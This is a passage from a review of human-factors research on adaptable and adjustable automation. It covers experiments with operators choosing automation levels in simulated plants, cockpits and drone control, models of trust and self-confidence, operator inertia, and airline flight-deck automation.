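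People kept the marker closer to the target at higher levels and with more reliable automation. Heart-rate measurements suggested lower workload. The researchers found no interaction between level and reliability, although the lumberjack effect might suggest that high automation would help much less, or even hurt, when it fails half the time.

This is weak evidence against the effect. The results cover each six-minute session, including the time when the automation was working, so they do not isolate how well people recovered. The failure signal also meant that people did not have to notice the failure themselves. The awareness score, taken from a questionnaire, was the sum of people's ratings of their understanding and spare attention, minus their rating of how demanding the task was. Automation that makes a task easier therefore raises the score even if people know no more than before.

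After each session, participants also said which level they would have chosen. They tended to prefer a lower level after seeing the automation fail repeatedly. This is a reasonable response, but it depends on people seeing failures, and at 99% reliability they have little reason to change levels.

A simple explanation for why awareness sometimes rises is that automation frees attention, which people can use to understand the system or to do something else. Research on driving fits this explanation. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who do other things know less about the road with automation than when they drive by hand. It also distinguishes cruise control that keeps a safe distance, where the driver still has to watch the road, from highly automated driving, where the driver can look away.

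The explanation is incomplete. Awareness fell in both the 1995 navigation task and the telerobot task, although neither had side tasks to distract people. In the meta-analysis, the number of tasks made no clear difference. A more recent meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), covers only partially automated cars. Vasta and Biondi aimed to reconcile studies that found a poor level of workload under automation with others that found about the same workload as in manual driving.

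### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

A large advantage of laboratory experiments is that the researcher can change the level of automation while keeping the task the same. In a real plant, the two change together. Jamieson and Skraaning ran into this problem when they reanalysed a 1998 study in which three experts had classified six realistic nuclear scenarios by level of automation. They tried to reproduce the classification by counting the automatic devices in use and how long each was active, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. Without controlled experiments, it would be very hard to tell whether operators struggled because of the automation or because the work was difficult.

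The drawback of this experimental control is that the participants are mostly students with at most a few hours of training. They have no long-practised skill to lose, so a ten-minute trial cannot test Bainbridge's concern that experts lose their skills under automation. The experiments therefore probably understate this harm.

Frequent failures also lead people to expect more of them, as when someone loses the automation three times in ten minutes. People often handle the first failure badly and later ones better, so an average over many failures hides how they handle the first, which matters most in a system that rarely breaks down. The nuclear experiment had a similar weakness, since a valve stayed open in all four scenarios and the crews had good reason to expect it by the second.

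Other features of these experiments may exaggerate the harm. Experimenters usually make automation fail at random, so participants cannot learn when to distrust it. An experienced pilot or controller may know that a tool does poorly in storms or crowded airspace, and watch it more closely in those conditions. Students tested alone at a screen also lack the colleagues, procedures and training that licensed crews have for dealing with faults.

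These safeguards do not always work. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley recount that the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly or checked them by hand. They were relying on an automatic warning, which failed to sound.

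## Experiments in which operators set the level

People in the experiments with fixed levels could not turn the automation down after it failed or up when they had too much to do. Supporters of adaptable automation expect that people who can change the level will get most of the routine performance of full automation while staying as aware and as ready to act as in manual work.

To test that, researchers need to compare user-set levels with a sensible fixed level. Even if user-set levels outperform manual control in routine work and full automation after a failure, a fixed intermediate level might do just as well without requiring the operator to choose a level. Few experiments have made this comparison. Most others compare user-set levels with system-set levels or with a more restricted version of the same interface.

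### A simulated plant in Idaho

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments from Idaho National Laboratory that did include a fixed intermediate level. The laboratory was interested in new types of nuclear reactor, but simulators and trained operators for these were hard to find, so it built a simulated chemical plant that a novice could learn to run.

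Water enters a heater tank, passes to a storage tank, and then goes to two mixing tanks, where pumps add a fictional chemical. Each mixing tank supplies one customer, who wants a certain concentration at a certain rate. The operator has to keep seven values within limits: the levels of all four tanks, the temperature of the heater tank, and the concentration in each mixing tank. The plant has four modes:

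- Manual: the person sets every valve, pump and heater.
- Intermediate: when a value is about to leave its limits, the computer proposes a correction and estimates the time left. The person confirms or dismisses the proposal, and can also make adjustments by hand.
- Adaptable: the person can hand any of four sections of the plant to the computer and take them back.
- Automatic: the computer runs everything, and the person watches and steps in if it fails.

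In the first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent an hour on the task. Le Blanc and colleagues expected the adaptable mode to give the best combination of performance and awareness, but found no difference between it and the intermediate mode. They were reluctant to conclude much from this because the students had little training, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. The students also handed over a similar number of actions in both modes, so the two may have been too alike to produce different results.

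For the second experiment, the laboratory recruited 16 of its own employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each took part for ten hours. Before the trials, they had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without triggering a safety shutdown, which happened whenever a value went far outside its limits. They then worked for 20 minutes in each mode in each of four sessions.

In every five-minute block, either a customer changed an order, which was routine, or a pump developed a fault. In some faults the automation failed and the person had to override it. In others a pump began to lose flow without any message reporting it. The table shows the average number of seconds per minute that the plant was outside its limits.

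| Mode | Before a changed order | During the changeover | After the changeover | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Automation was better than manual control in routine work and worse after a fault, the same trade-off as in the 2014 meta-analysis. With the intermediate mode, people recovered from faults almost as well as under manual control, but it helped only a little with changed orders. The adaptable mode was closer to full automation. It had 83% of full automation's advantage over manual control in the minute after a changeover, and 56% of its disadvantage after a fault.

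### Why user-set levels resembled full automation

This is probably because people let the computer run most of the plant. In the quiet minute before an order changed, the plant was outside its limits for less than a second in the adaptable mode, which people running several tanks by hand would probably not have managed. This is an inference, because Le Blanc and colleagues did not report how much people delegated in the second experiment.

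The rules for delegating also encouraged it. People could hand over a section only if the computer already controlled everything upstream of it, which allowed only six of the 16 possible combinations of the four sections. The faults occurred in pumps that fed the mixing tanks, at the downstream end. Anyone who wanted help with a mixing tank also had to hand over the storage tank and the heater. That left at most the other mixing tank to run by hand, so they could not stay in practice on the heater.

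When a pump failed, people who had delegated its tank to the computer faced much the same task as people using full automation. Both groups had to notice that a value was drifting, identify the faulty pump, take over from the computer and find a new setting. People in manual mode were already setting that pump themselves, and those in the intermediate mode had been reading and approving corrections to it.

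The automatic mode was also partly adaptable, because people could right-click any pump or valve to switch it to manual and later switch it back. They could therefore choose between manual and automatic control in both modes, and the main difference was how the display presented that choice. The adaptable screen made delegation a normal part of the job, with a pair of buttons for each section, while the automatic screen presented manual control as something for emergencies. The experiment is thus a better test of two ways of offering control than of whether people should have it at all.

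Questions testing participants' awareness did little to explain the results. The simulation froze three times in each trial, and participants had to say which values were outside their limits and what had happened in the past three minutes. On the second question, the average score out of 6 was 5.81 in manual mode, 5.74 in the intermediate and adaptable modes, and 5.73 in automatic mode. Nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the questions were too easy to show whether people understood the plant well enough to repair it.

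Participants rated the adaptable mode the most stable and least complex of the four, and said it left them the most spare mental capacity. Only full automation had a lower workload rating. Participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between modes. But after a fault, the plant was out of limits for twice as long in the adaptable mode as in manual mode, which participants could not have known from how the work felt.

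Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that adaptable automation fulfils half of its promise. That is fair if recovery matters most, but if every second outside the limits does equal harm, the adaptable mode performs slightly better than the others. Its total time outside the limits during the changeover, the minute after it and the minute after a fault was 20.5 seconds, against 21.8 for intermediate, 22.0 for automatic and 24.4 for manual. In a real plant, routine changes would greatly outnumber faults, which favours the adaptable mode further. But a fault there could do far more damage than a batch of the wrong strength, and operators would have had much less recent practice at dealing with faults.

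These are averages from 16 people, without significance tests, and the participants varied widely. After a fault, the best participant's plant was outside its limits for 2 seconds on average and the worst participant's for 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns after faults, about half the total for all participants. The average time outside the limits after a fault also fell with practice, from 15.1 seconds on the first day of trials to 8.1 on the fourth, a bigger change than the gap between the intermediate and adaptable modes. Regular practice at recovering from faults may therefore help operators as much as the right choice of mode.

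### A brain signal against a button

In the Idaho plant, a setting lasted until the person changed it, so choosing took little effort. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) tested a system in which people had to choose repeatedly.

Students did several tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. They kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks, and watched an automatic monitor for faults that it failed to correct. They also had to remember the readings on a set of gauges. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic.

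In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded each person's brain activity, and every two seconds the computer recalculated an index of how engaged the person was. It switched the joystick task on and off to keep this index steady. In the second experiment, people switched the task themselves by pressing the space bar, which automated it for ten seconds.

Each experiment also had a yoked control group, in which each person received the same switches at the same times as a partner in the main group but had no influence over them. Partners therefore had equal amounts of automation, so a difference between the groups should come from control over the switching rather than the amount of help. An earlier manuscript of the paper, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, gives the averages.

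| What switched the joystick task | Workload rating | Fuel error | Faults caught | Gauges recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own brain signals | 58.6 | 160 | 87% | 68% |
| A partner's brain signals | 63.3 | 146 | 77% | 61% |
| The person's own button | 73.5 | 183 | 89% | 64% |
| A partner's button | 60.5 | 128 | 82% | 71% |

People with the button reported a higher workload than their partners and managed the fuel worse. These were the only statistically significant differences between the button groups. In the brain-signal experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly overall, but people whose attitudes made them prone to complacency remembered more gauges when their own brain signals controlled the switching.

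This is good evidence that choosing when to get help adds work. The partners had the same help, and they found the job easier than the people who chose when to use it, even though the help came and went without warning, which should have been disruptive. The result supports Rouse's objection that an overloaded operator has no spare capacity for managing an aid.

The result may not hold for other systems, because each press of the space bar turned on automatic control for only ten seconds. Keeping it on for a whole 15-minute trial would have taken 90 presses, and most people had it on for only about 7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or one that users set themselves, might have suited people better.

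People who pressed the button more often did worse at the joystick task and reported a higher workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that pressing it distracted them. But people who were struggling could equally have pressed it more because they had more reason to ask for help.

Comparing the button directly with the brain signals gives weaker evidence because the two groups came from separate experiments. In the manuscript, the only significant difference was higher workload with the button. The published article also reports that people with the brain-triggered system knew the gauge readings better.

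### Supervising several drones

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises an experiment that Kidwell and colleagues published in 2012. The experiment used a US Air Force simulation in which one person assigns targets to several drones, plans their routes and analyses their pictures. In some trials, participants set the level of automation for analysing pictures and could change it at any time. In others, the computer changed the level according to how well they were doing.

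When people set the level themselves, they took slightly longer over the pictures but did slightly better at detecting changes, a separate task. Kidwell and colleagues also found that people had a higher workload and were more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level may keep people alert to the unexpected. The experiment had no yoked group, however, so the benefit might have come from the particular levels people chose.

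The benefit might also have come simply from variety. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, people did better when the computer adjusted the level to their performance than when the level was fixed. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, then adjusted the level to performance for one group and changed it after set periods for another. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, though with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference. If any change of level renews attention, users may benefit from changing it now and then even when they choose poorly.

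The first version of the performance-based system tended to keep automation at a high level. The computer raised the level when people did badly and lowered it when they did well enough. But people already got better results at a high level, which made the threshold for lowering it harder to meet. The researchers had to change the rules so that the level went down more easily than it went up. Operators who judge a level by how well the work is going may also leave it high, and designers can't adjust the thresholds that operators use.

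Letting people choose a level for each task separately also risks slowing them down. In other experiments with the drone simulation, people first assigned targets and then planned the routes to them. They worked faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun think that people with mixed levels lost track of what the computer was doing for them. The researchers set the levels in these experiments, but users who set each task separately could easily choose the same mixtures.

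### Plays in a robot game

Playbook, which lets users delegate named tasks in as much detail as they like, has produced more favourable results. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag (*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, 2005). One person directed up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. The person could call plays, steer the robots from point to point, or do both.

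In the first experiment, missions were faster and more successful with the delegation interface when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual steering, although their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the instructions could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces were better than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

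The second experiment comes closest to a direct test of user-set levels, because the restricted interfaces in effect fixed the level at plays or at manual steering. Having both options probably worked best because no set of plays suits every situation, and steering lets the user deal with the exceptions. But in this game, the benefit of flexibility disappeared somewhere between four robots and eight. People with more robots to supervise have less time to decide how to instruct each one.

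Mission success and speed measure routine performance, not how well operators would recover if a play went wrong or if they met an emergency after relying on plays for a long time.

A better interface can reduce the time it takes to give instructions. Ruff and Calhoun describe one in which the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map into the drone's future path. This usually took less than a minute. They estimated that it would take the operator 90% less time than flying the same path by hand, though nobody flew those paths for comparison.

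### Choosing under noise

If people struggle to manage automation under strain, letting them set its level should work badly in stressful conditions. Two experiments tested this using noise as the source of stress. Participants trained for three or four hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then worked for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

The first experiment had 36 participants in three groups. One group set the level of automation themselves. In the second group, certain events triggered changes in the level, and in the third, the participants' own performance triggered them. No group clearly performed better than the others. Those who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and reported more confidence in themselves. Those with performance-based changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

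This is the opposite of Bailey and colleagues' result on workload, but the systems were very different. The participants in the noise experiment had hours of training and did not have to renew their choice every ten seconds. A computer that intervenes whenever someone does badly may also be more stressful to work with than one that responds to brain activity the person cannot feel.

In the second experiment, all 60 participants chose the level of automation. Some were free to choose when they liked, some received prompts, and some had to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels when it was noisy. Those who had to choose did marginally better than the rest.

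People under moderate, continuous stress can therefore still choose sensibly, which limits how far Rouse's objection applies. However, a sudden emergency does not give people time to adapt, as hours of noise do. The small advantage of a compulsory choice also suggests that systems could help people who forget to reconsider their settings by requiring them to do so at suitable moments.

### Letting pilots decide on handoffs

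In another compromise, the system suggests a change of level and the user accepts or refuses it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a US Army laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

The aviators steered, managed fuel, monitored lights and answered radio calls in a newer version of the tasks that Bailey's students had done. The computer estimated the pilot's workload from a model of the tasks in progress. When estimated workload was too high, the computer selected a task to automate, and when it was too low, a task to give back to the pilot. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the computer made the change and the pilot could not alter it. Each condition had a version with a panel showing the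 estimated workload and the computer's thresholds, and a version without the panel.

The simulation froze at intervals so that operators could answer three kinds of question. Perception questions were about what was on the screen, comprehension questions about the wider situation, and projection questions about what would happen next. A score of 1 is perfect.

| | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel |
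|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Projection | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Pilots who decided on handoffs themselves scored much higher on comprehension but lower on perception, and neither method of handoff was better overall on projection. Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs preserve awareness, but this is true only of comprehension, one of its three parts.

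Even the improvement in comprehension has a narrow explanation. One comprehension question was which tasks had been under automatic control in the last round, and pilots who had approved each change themselves had an advantage in remembering this. Knowing which tasks are automated is valuable, but a pilot can know this without understanding the flight.

The decisions did not significantly increase the pilots' workload, unlike the button in Bailey's experiment. The computer identified when a change might help, so the pilots only had to say yes or no. They also scored higher on the radio task when handoffs were voluntary (62 and 77 in the two versions) than when they were forced (48 and 41).

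Vogl and colleagues also report that pilots trusted the automation more when they chose to hand tasks over. The evidence is mostly from eye tracking, which showed that pilots spent less time looking at tasks they had handed over. Their own ratings of the automation did not change significantly. The researchers interpret the eye-tracking result as well-judged trust, but the automation was only about 80% reliable, so looking away could also be complacency.

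The report recommends hiding the panel that shows the computer's workings during demanding flights, on the grounds that it increased workload and reduced awareness. The report's own averages do not support this well. With the panel, pilots combined their tasks more efficiently, caught more of the warning lights and scored higher on projection, although their comprehension was lower. In a 2025 test, letting users decide how much the system explains did not make them more accurate.

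### Results by outcome

Separating the results by outcome and by what each experiment used for comparison resolves much of the apparent disagreement about whether user-set levels work.

| Outcome | User-set levels better | Little or no difference | User-set levels worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Idaho plant, against the intermediate mode; RoboFlag with four robots; Army pilots' radio task | Noise experiment, against system-set levels; RoboFlag with eight robots | Fuel management with the button; speed of analysing drone pictures |
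| Response to faults | Idaho plant, against full automation | | Idaho plant, against the intermediate mode and manual control |
| Awareness | Army pilots' comprehension; detecting changes in the drone simulation | Idaho plant; Army pilots' projection | Army pilots' perception; knowledge of gauges, against brain signals |
| Workload | Idaho plant, against the intermediate mode; noise experiment, against performance-based changes | Army pilots | The button; the drone simulation; RoboFlag, slightly |
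| Confidence | Noise experiment; drone simulation | | |

Letting operators set the level improves routine performance most clearly when the alternative is a restrictive fixed level and the operator's choice lasts. Choosing adds much more workload when people have to do it every few seconds than when a setting stays in place or the computer suggests the change.

The evidence on faults is the most limited, coming from one simulation with 16 people, who met a fault about every ten minutes. Nobody in these experiments worked with adjustable automation for months, so the results cannot show whether people who freely choose the level would get enough manual practice to stay skilled.

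People who set the level are more aware of how the work is divided, because they arranged it. The experiments give little reason to think that they also know more about the plant or the aircraft.

Confidence was the only measure that improved in every study that reported it. Greater confidence could help people step in when they should, but it could also mislead them, as the Idaho participants' ratings suggest, because people who feel in charge of a system while it is working well may still be slow to recover it when it fails.

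## Which levels people choose and how often they change them

Adjustable automation keeps people in control only if they adjust it. Someone who picks a level on the first day and never reconsiders it effectively has fixed automation, though they chose the setting. Several researchers have therefore recorded which levels people choose, how long they keep them and what prompts a change.

### Favourite levels

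*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (Sauer and Chavaillaz, 2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people used a simulation of a complex workplace with up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them used one favourite level more than half the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to the lowest and highest. Most people rarely switched levels, and when they did, it was usually by a small step.

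In one experiment, forty people used a simulation with six levels of automation. They trained for three hours with automation that was either 100% or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Most chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them, though preferred levels varied a lot from person to person. Most people seldom switched levels, whatever reliability they had experienced in training.

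Participants with the completely reliable system still became complacent. They had reason to check it, because they could not know that it would never make a mistake. They kept the authority to decide, but their decisions were worth less because they did less checking.

In *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, clinicians considered different levels of automation for clinical paperwork, including turning speech into text. They also preferred the middle, choosing medium automation most often for every task. More than 70% rated low automation as safe or safe with caution, while about a third rated high automation as probably or definitely unsafe. The results record opinions of the levels rather than actual use, and people may favour the middle of a scale because it looks like a reasonable compromise.

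People may also choose less help than is good for them. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people collect evidence about ship movements with a machine-learning aid. During training, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could choose, they did less of both, although they still performed better than they had without the aid.

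### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

The best-known explanation for these choices is that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. It comes from *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), which reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the plant by hand or use its three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and each person's bias together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. The biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation.

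Lee and Moray published the model in 1994. In it, people's use of automation depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on their recent use of automation, and on individual bias. The effect of the difference follows an S-shaped curve, which Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, write as:

Chance of using automatic control = 100% / (1 + e^(−k(D − b)))

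Here D is trust minus self-confidence, k sets how steep the curve is, and b is the difference at which a person is equally likely to choose either mode. Gao and Lee fitted the curve to simulated operators and got 5.13 for k and −0.09 for b. Because b is slightly negative, these operators were more likely to choose automation when their trust equalled their self-confidence. The table applies the formula to invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

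| Trust in the machine | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance of using automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 25% |

An operator who starts in the first row and loses trust after a series of faults might move to the last. The two middle rows show why trust alone doesn't reliably predict whether someone will use a machine. An expert who trusts it may still prefer to work by hand, while a novice may leave it on despite distrusting it.

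Lack of practice could also push a person towards more automation by lowering their self-confidence. In the model, if someone's trust in the machine is 0.8 and their self-confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5, their chance of using automatic control rises from 61% to 88%. But if their skill fades and their confidence doesn't, they may take over by hand when they are no longer good at it.

Later evidence partly supports the model. Three experiments in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used automation. Making a warehouse task harder did not change how much they used it, but the model would not predict a change, because their self-confidence did not change either. When the task was to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest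 versions, and a further experiment found that use depended on how demanding the work felt. Patton also reviewed studies that measured both trust and use, and concluded that the two are not strongly correlated.

In other experiments, people chose repeatedly among four modes, from manual to supervisory control. Their choices depended more on which automation they had used before and for how long than on trust, workload or how well they thought each mode performed. This fits the part of the model about previous use better than the part about comparing trust with confidence. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, by Williams, Yuh and Jain, has since modelled trust and self-confidence as quantities that develop together.

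### Differences in attention

People also differ in attentional control, the ability to focus, ignore distractions and move attention between tasks. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tested whether attentional control affects the level people choose. They gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control and asked how much help they would want from a computer that was right 90% of the time. Students with low scores wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, and those with high scores wanted 61.5%.

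Thirty-six of these students, half with low scores and half with high ones, then had to tell short lines on a screen from long-lasting ones, and short tones from longer ones. They could switch between four levels as often as they liked:

- The student works alone.
- The student answers, then sees the computer's answer and may change their own.
- The student answers first for one side of the screen or one ear, and the computer answers first for the other.
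- The computer answers, and the student has three seconds to veto it.

Hardly anyone used the third level, perhaps because it required two ways of working at once. Students with low attentional control spent 44% of their time at the highest level and 14% working alone, compared with 29% and 30% for those with high attentional control. Thropp and colleagues describe this as a clear relationship in their abstract, but the overall difference between the groups' choices was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore a small difference in what students said they wanted and a similar tendency in what they did.

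It is also possible to work out which level was best in this experiment. The students' average score on the lines was equivalent to an unbiased person being right about 72% of the time, and on the tones about 86%. The computer was right 90% of the time on both, so the students should have left the lines to it and vetoed almost nothing. They adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. They used the highest level more for lines than for tones, and more when they had both tasks at once (41% of the time) than when they had one (30%).

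In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to a fixed level, and these students generally did better than those who had chosen their own. Because the comparison is between separate experiments, it is only suggestive, but it supports the researchers' warning that people may want a different amount of control than they need.

### Turning automation on with and without a prompt

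In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) separately measured how long automation was on, whether the person turned it on unprompted, and whether they turned it on after a prompt. Duration alone does not show why someone turned automation on. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they managed fuel, tracked a target, answered radio calls and monitored a system. They could automate any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt appeared when their performance on one fell too low.

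When aviators turned automation on without a prompt, their choice depended on the task. Across 68 trials, they automated fuel management in 59 and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and monitoring in 24. Fuel management and tracking need continual adjustment, so automating them saves more work. Whether aviators accepted a prompt depended on how busy they felt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

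Neither general trust in automation nor trust in this system predicted any of the three measures. This is weak evidence against Lee and Moray's model, because Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, and under the model trust alone would not predict much.

The experienced aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 90% or 70% reliable, even though the error rate was three times as high at 70%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability seemed good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short for busy people to notice the difference.

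The total time automation stayed on was more strongly linked to turning it on unprompted than to accepting a prompt. Ranes and colleagues conclude that people keep using automation for longer when it was their own idea. A simpler possible explanation is that prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, when less of the trial remained.

### Feeling in control

People may also choose a level for how it makes them feel. A sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot and to rate how much agency they would feel. The table shows the ratings calculated from their statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

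| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It works by itself, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It works by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user fully trusts the operator |

Involving another person or company reduced the sense of agency by about 2 points, more than twice as much as having the robot act by itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. If so, users of adaptable automation could set the terms in advance, hand over the work and still feel that it was theirs.

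The comparison is not quite fair, however. Participants were told that they could take over the robot that users taught with a controller if they disliked what it was doing. They were not told this about the manufacturer's robot, and were told that it might start some tasks without being asked. Their ratings may reflect the chance to take over more than who programmed the robot.

Participants' preferences also changed with the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the two robots that work by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves. They were all under 35, came from one American university and had only watched a video of the robot, so they had not experienced the effort of steering it.

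Feeling in control also differs from being in control, as the Idaho experiment showed. A setting that preserves the feeling could make people less likely to notice that they no longer influence the result.

### A sensible preference or inertia

People who rarely change levels may have found one that suits them. Someone who wants help but distrusts the machine's judgement can reasonably choose a level where the machine does most of the work but leaves the decision to them, whether it is 60% or 100% reliable. Staying at one level also avoids the effort of switching, which added to people's workload in the experiment with the ten-second button. Because people prefer such different levels, letting each person choose their own may be a large part of the benefit of adaptable automation, even if they soon stop changing it.

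The other possibility is that people stay at a level out of inertia, after it has stopped being the best one. The time they spend there cannot distinguish inertia from preference, because someone who forgets about the setting after the first minute will appear to have a very strong preference.

Gao and Lee's model shows how inertia can arise. In it, a person's preference for automatic control moves gradually towards the actual difference between the machine's ability and their own. The person switches modes only when their preference for the other mode passes a threshold of 0.27.

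Suppose an operator is using automatic control with a preference of +0.4. If a large fault makes the machine worse than the operator by 0.6, the preference moves halfway towards −0.6 at each step, first to −0.1 and then to −0.35. The second step takes it past −0.27, so the operator switches to manual. If a smaller fault makes the machine worse by only 0.2, the preference falls to +0.1, then −0.05, and eventually settles near −0.2. It never reaches −0.27, so apart from random variation, the operator stays with automatic control indefinitely, even though manual control would be better.

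Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. People usually spent a whole four-minute trial in one mode, and more of them switched to manual as the faults in the automation grew. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth far more often than the people did. With a threshold of 0.7, they never changed their first choice. A threshold of 0.27 reproduced the data well, though Gao and Lee had chosen it partly because it did.

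Inertia is worse when people cannot see how well the automation works when they are not using it. Someone who ignores a radar display can still see whether it is working, but someone who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators who could observe the automation only while using it were slower to return to it after it recovered. They suggest this may explain why trust did not fully recover in an experiment with an automatic pump, while people in other studies returned to automation without delay. In the 2000 model's terms, people may therefore find it harder to keep an appropriate level for action than for information acquisition.

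Some tasks have no single best setting. In a driving simulator, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared cars whose wheels turned more or less for the same movement of the steering wheel. The more sensitive steering was harder to use on straight roads but easier in curves. A driver who kept one setting would therefore have the wrong one for part of any journey that included both, although steering sensitivity is not itself a level of automation.

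Both readings are probably right in different conditions. People respond to large, visible changes, such as a serious fault or a second task, but much less to small or hidden ones, such as a machine that is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. Ignoring a small difference is sensible during a two-hour experiment, when the loss may be smaller than the effort of switching. In a job that lasts for years, switching takes effort once but the loss from the wrong level continues every day, so ignoring the difference does more harm.

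If a system requires people to review their level, as in the noise experiment, the timing of the review matters. The Army aviators were most willing to accept a prompt for more automation when they were busy. Operators are more likely to consider a lower level if asked during a quiet period, when they have time to do more of the work themselves.

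## Selectable automation in cockpits, air defence and cars

Participants in the experiments used adjustable automation for a few days at most. Airline pilots and air-defence crews have chosen between manual and automatic control for decades, and many drivers now do so on ordinary trips. Their experience involves conditions missing from the laboratory, such as years of habit, company rules and real danger, but there is rarely a comparison with people who did the same work at a fixed level of automation.

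### How airline pilots divide the flying

Several systems in a modern airliner can each take over part of the flying. The flight management system stores the route and calculates heights and speeds for it. The flight director shows the pilot how to pitch and bank, but the pilot moves the controls. The autopilot moves the controls itself, and the autothrottle adjusts engine thrust.

Pilots can switch the last three on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, lists five of them as examples for pilots to practise, such as flying by hand with the autothrottle on. Each system also has modes. For example, the autopilot can descend at a rate the pilot has chosen or follow the route in the flight management system.

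Pilots have to change these settings often. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group that included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, combined accident and incident reports with interviews and notes from cockpit observers on normal flights. In the observers' data, only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it. Controllers shorten routes, change runways and impose speeds, and the pilot must then either reprogram the flight management system or drop to a simpler mode. The software can't handle some instructions properly. One airline described a type of flight management system that accepted an order to reach a certain height by a certain point, but then gave the pilots wrong guidance.

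After such a change, many crews left the automation to follow its own calculations, even when these produced an inefficient descent. Observers usually marked a crew down only for intervening badly. The best crews intervened, using various modes to get back to a good path. The inaction of many crews looks like the inertia in the experiments, here among professionals who were free to change the setting.

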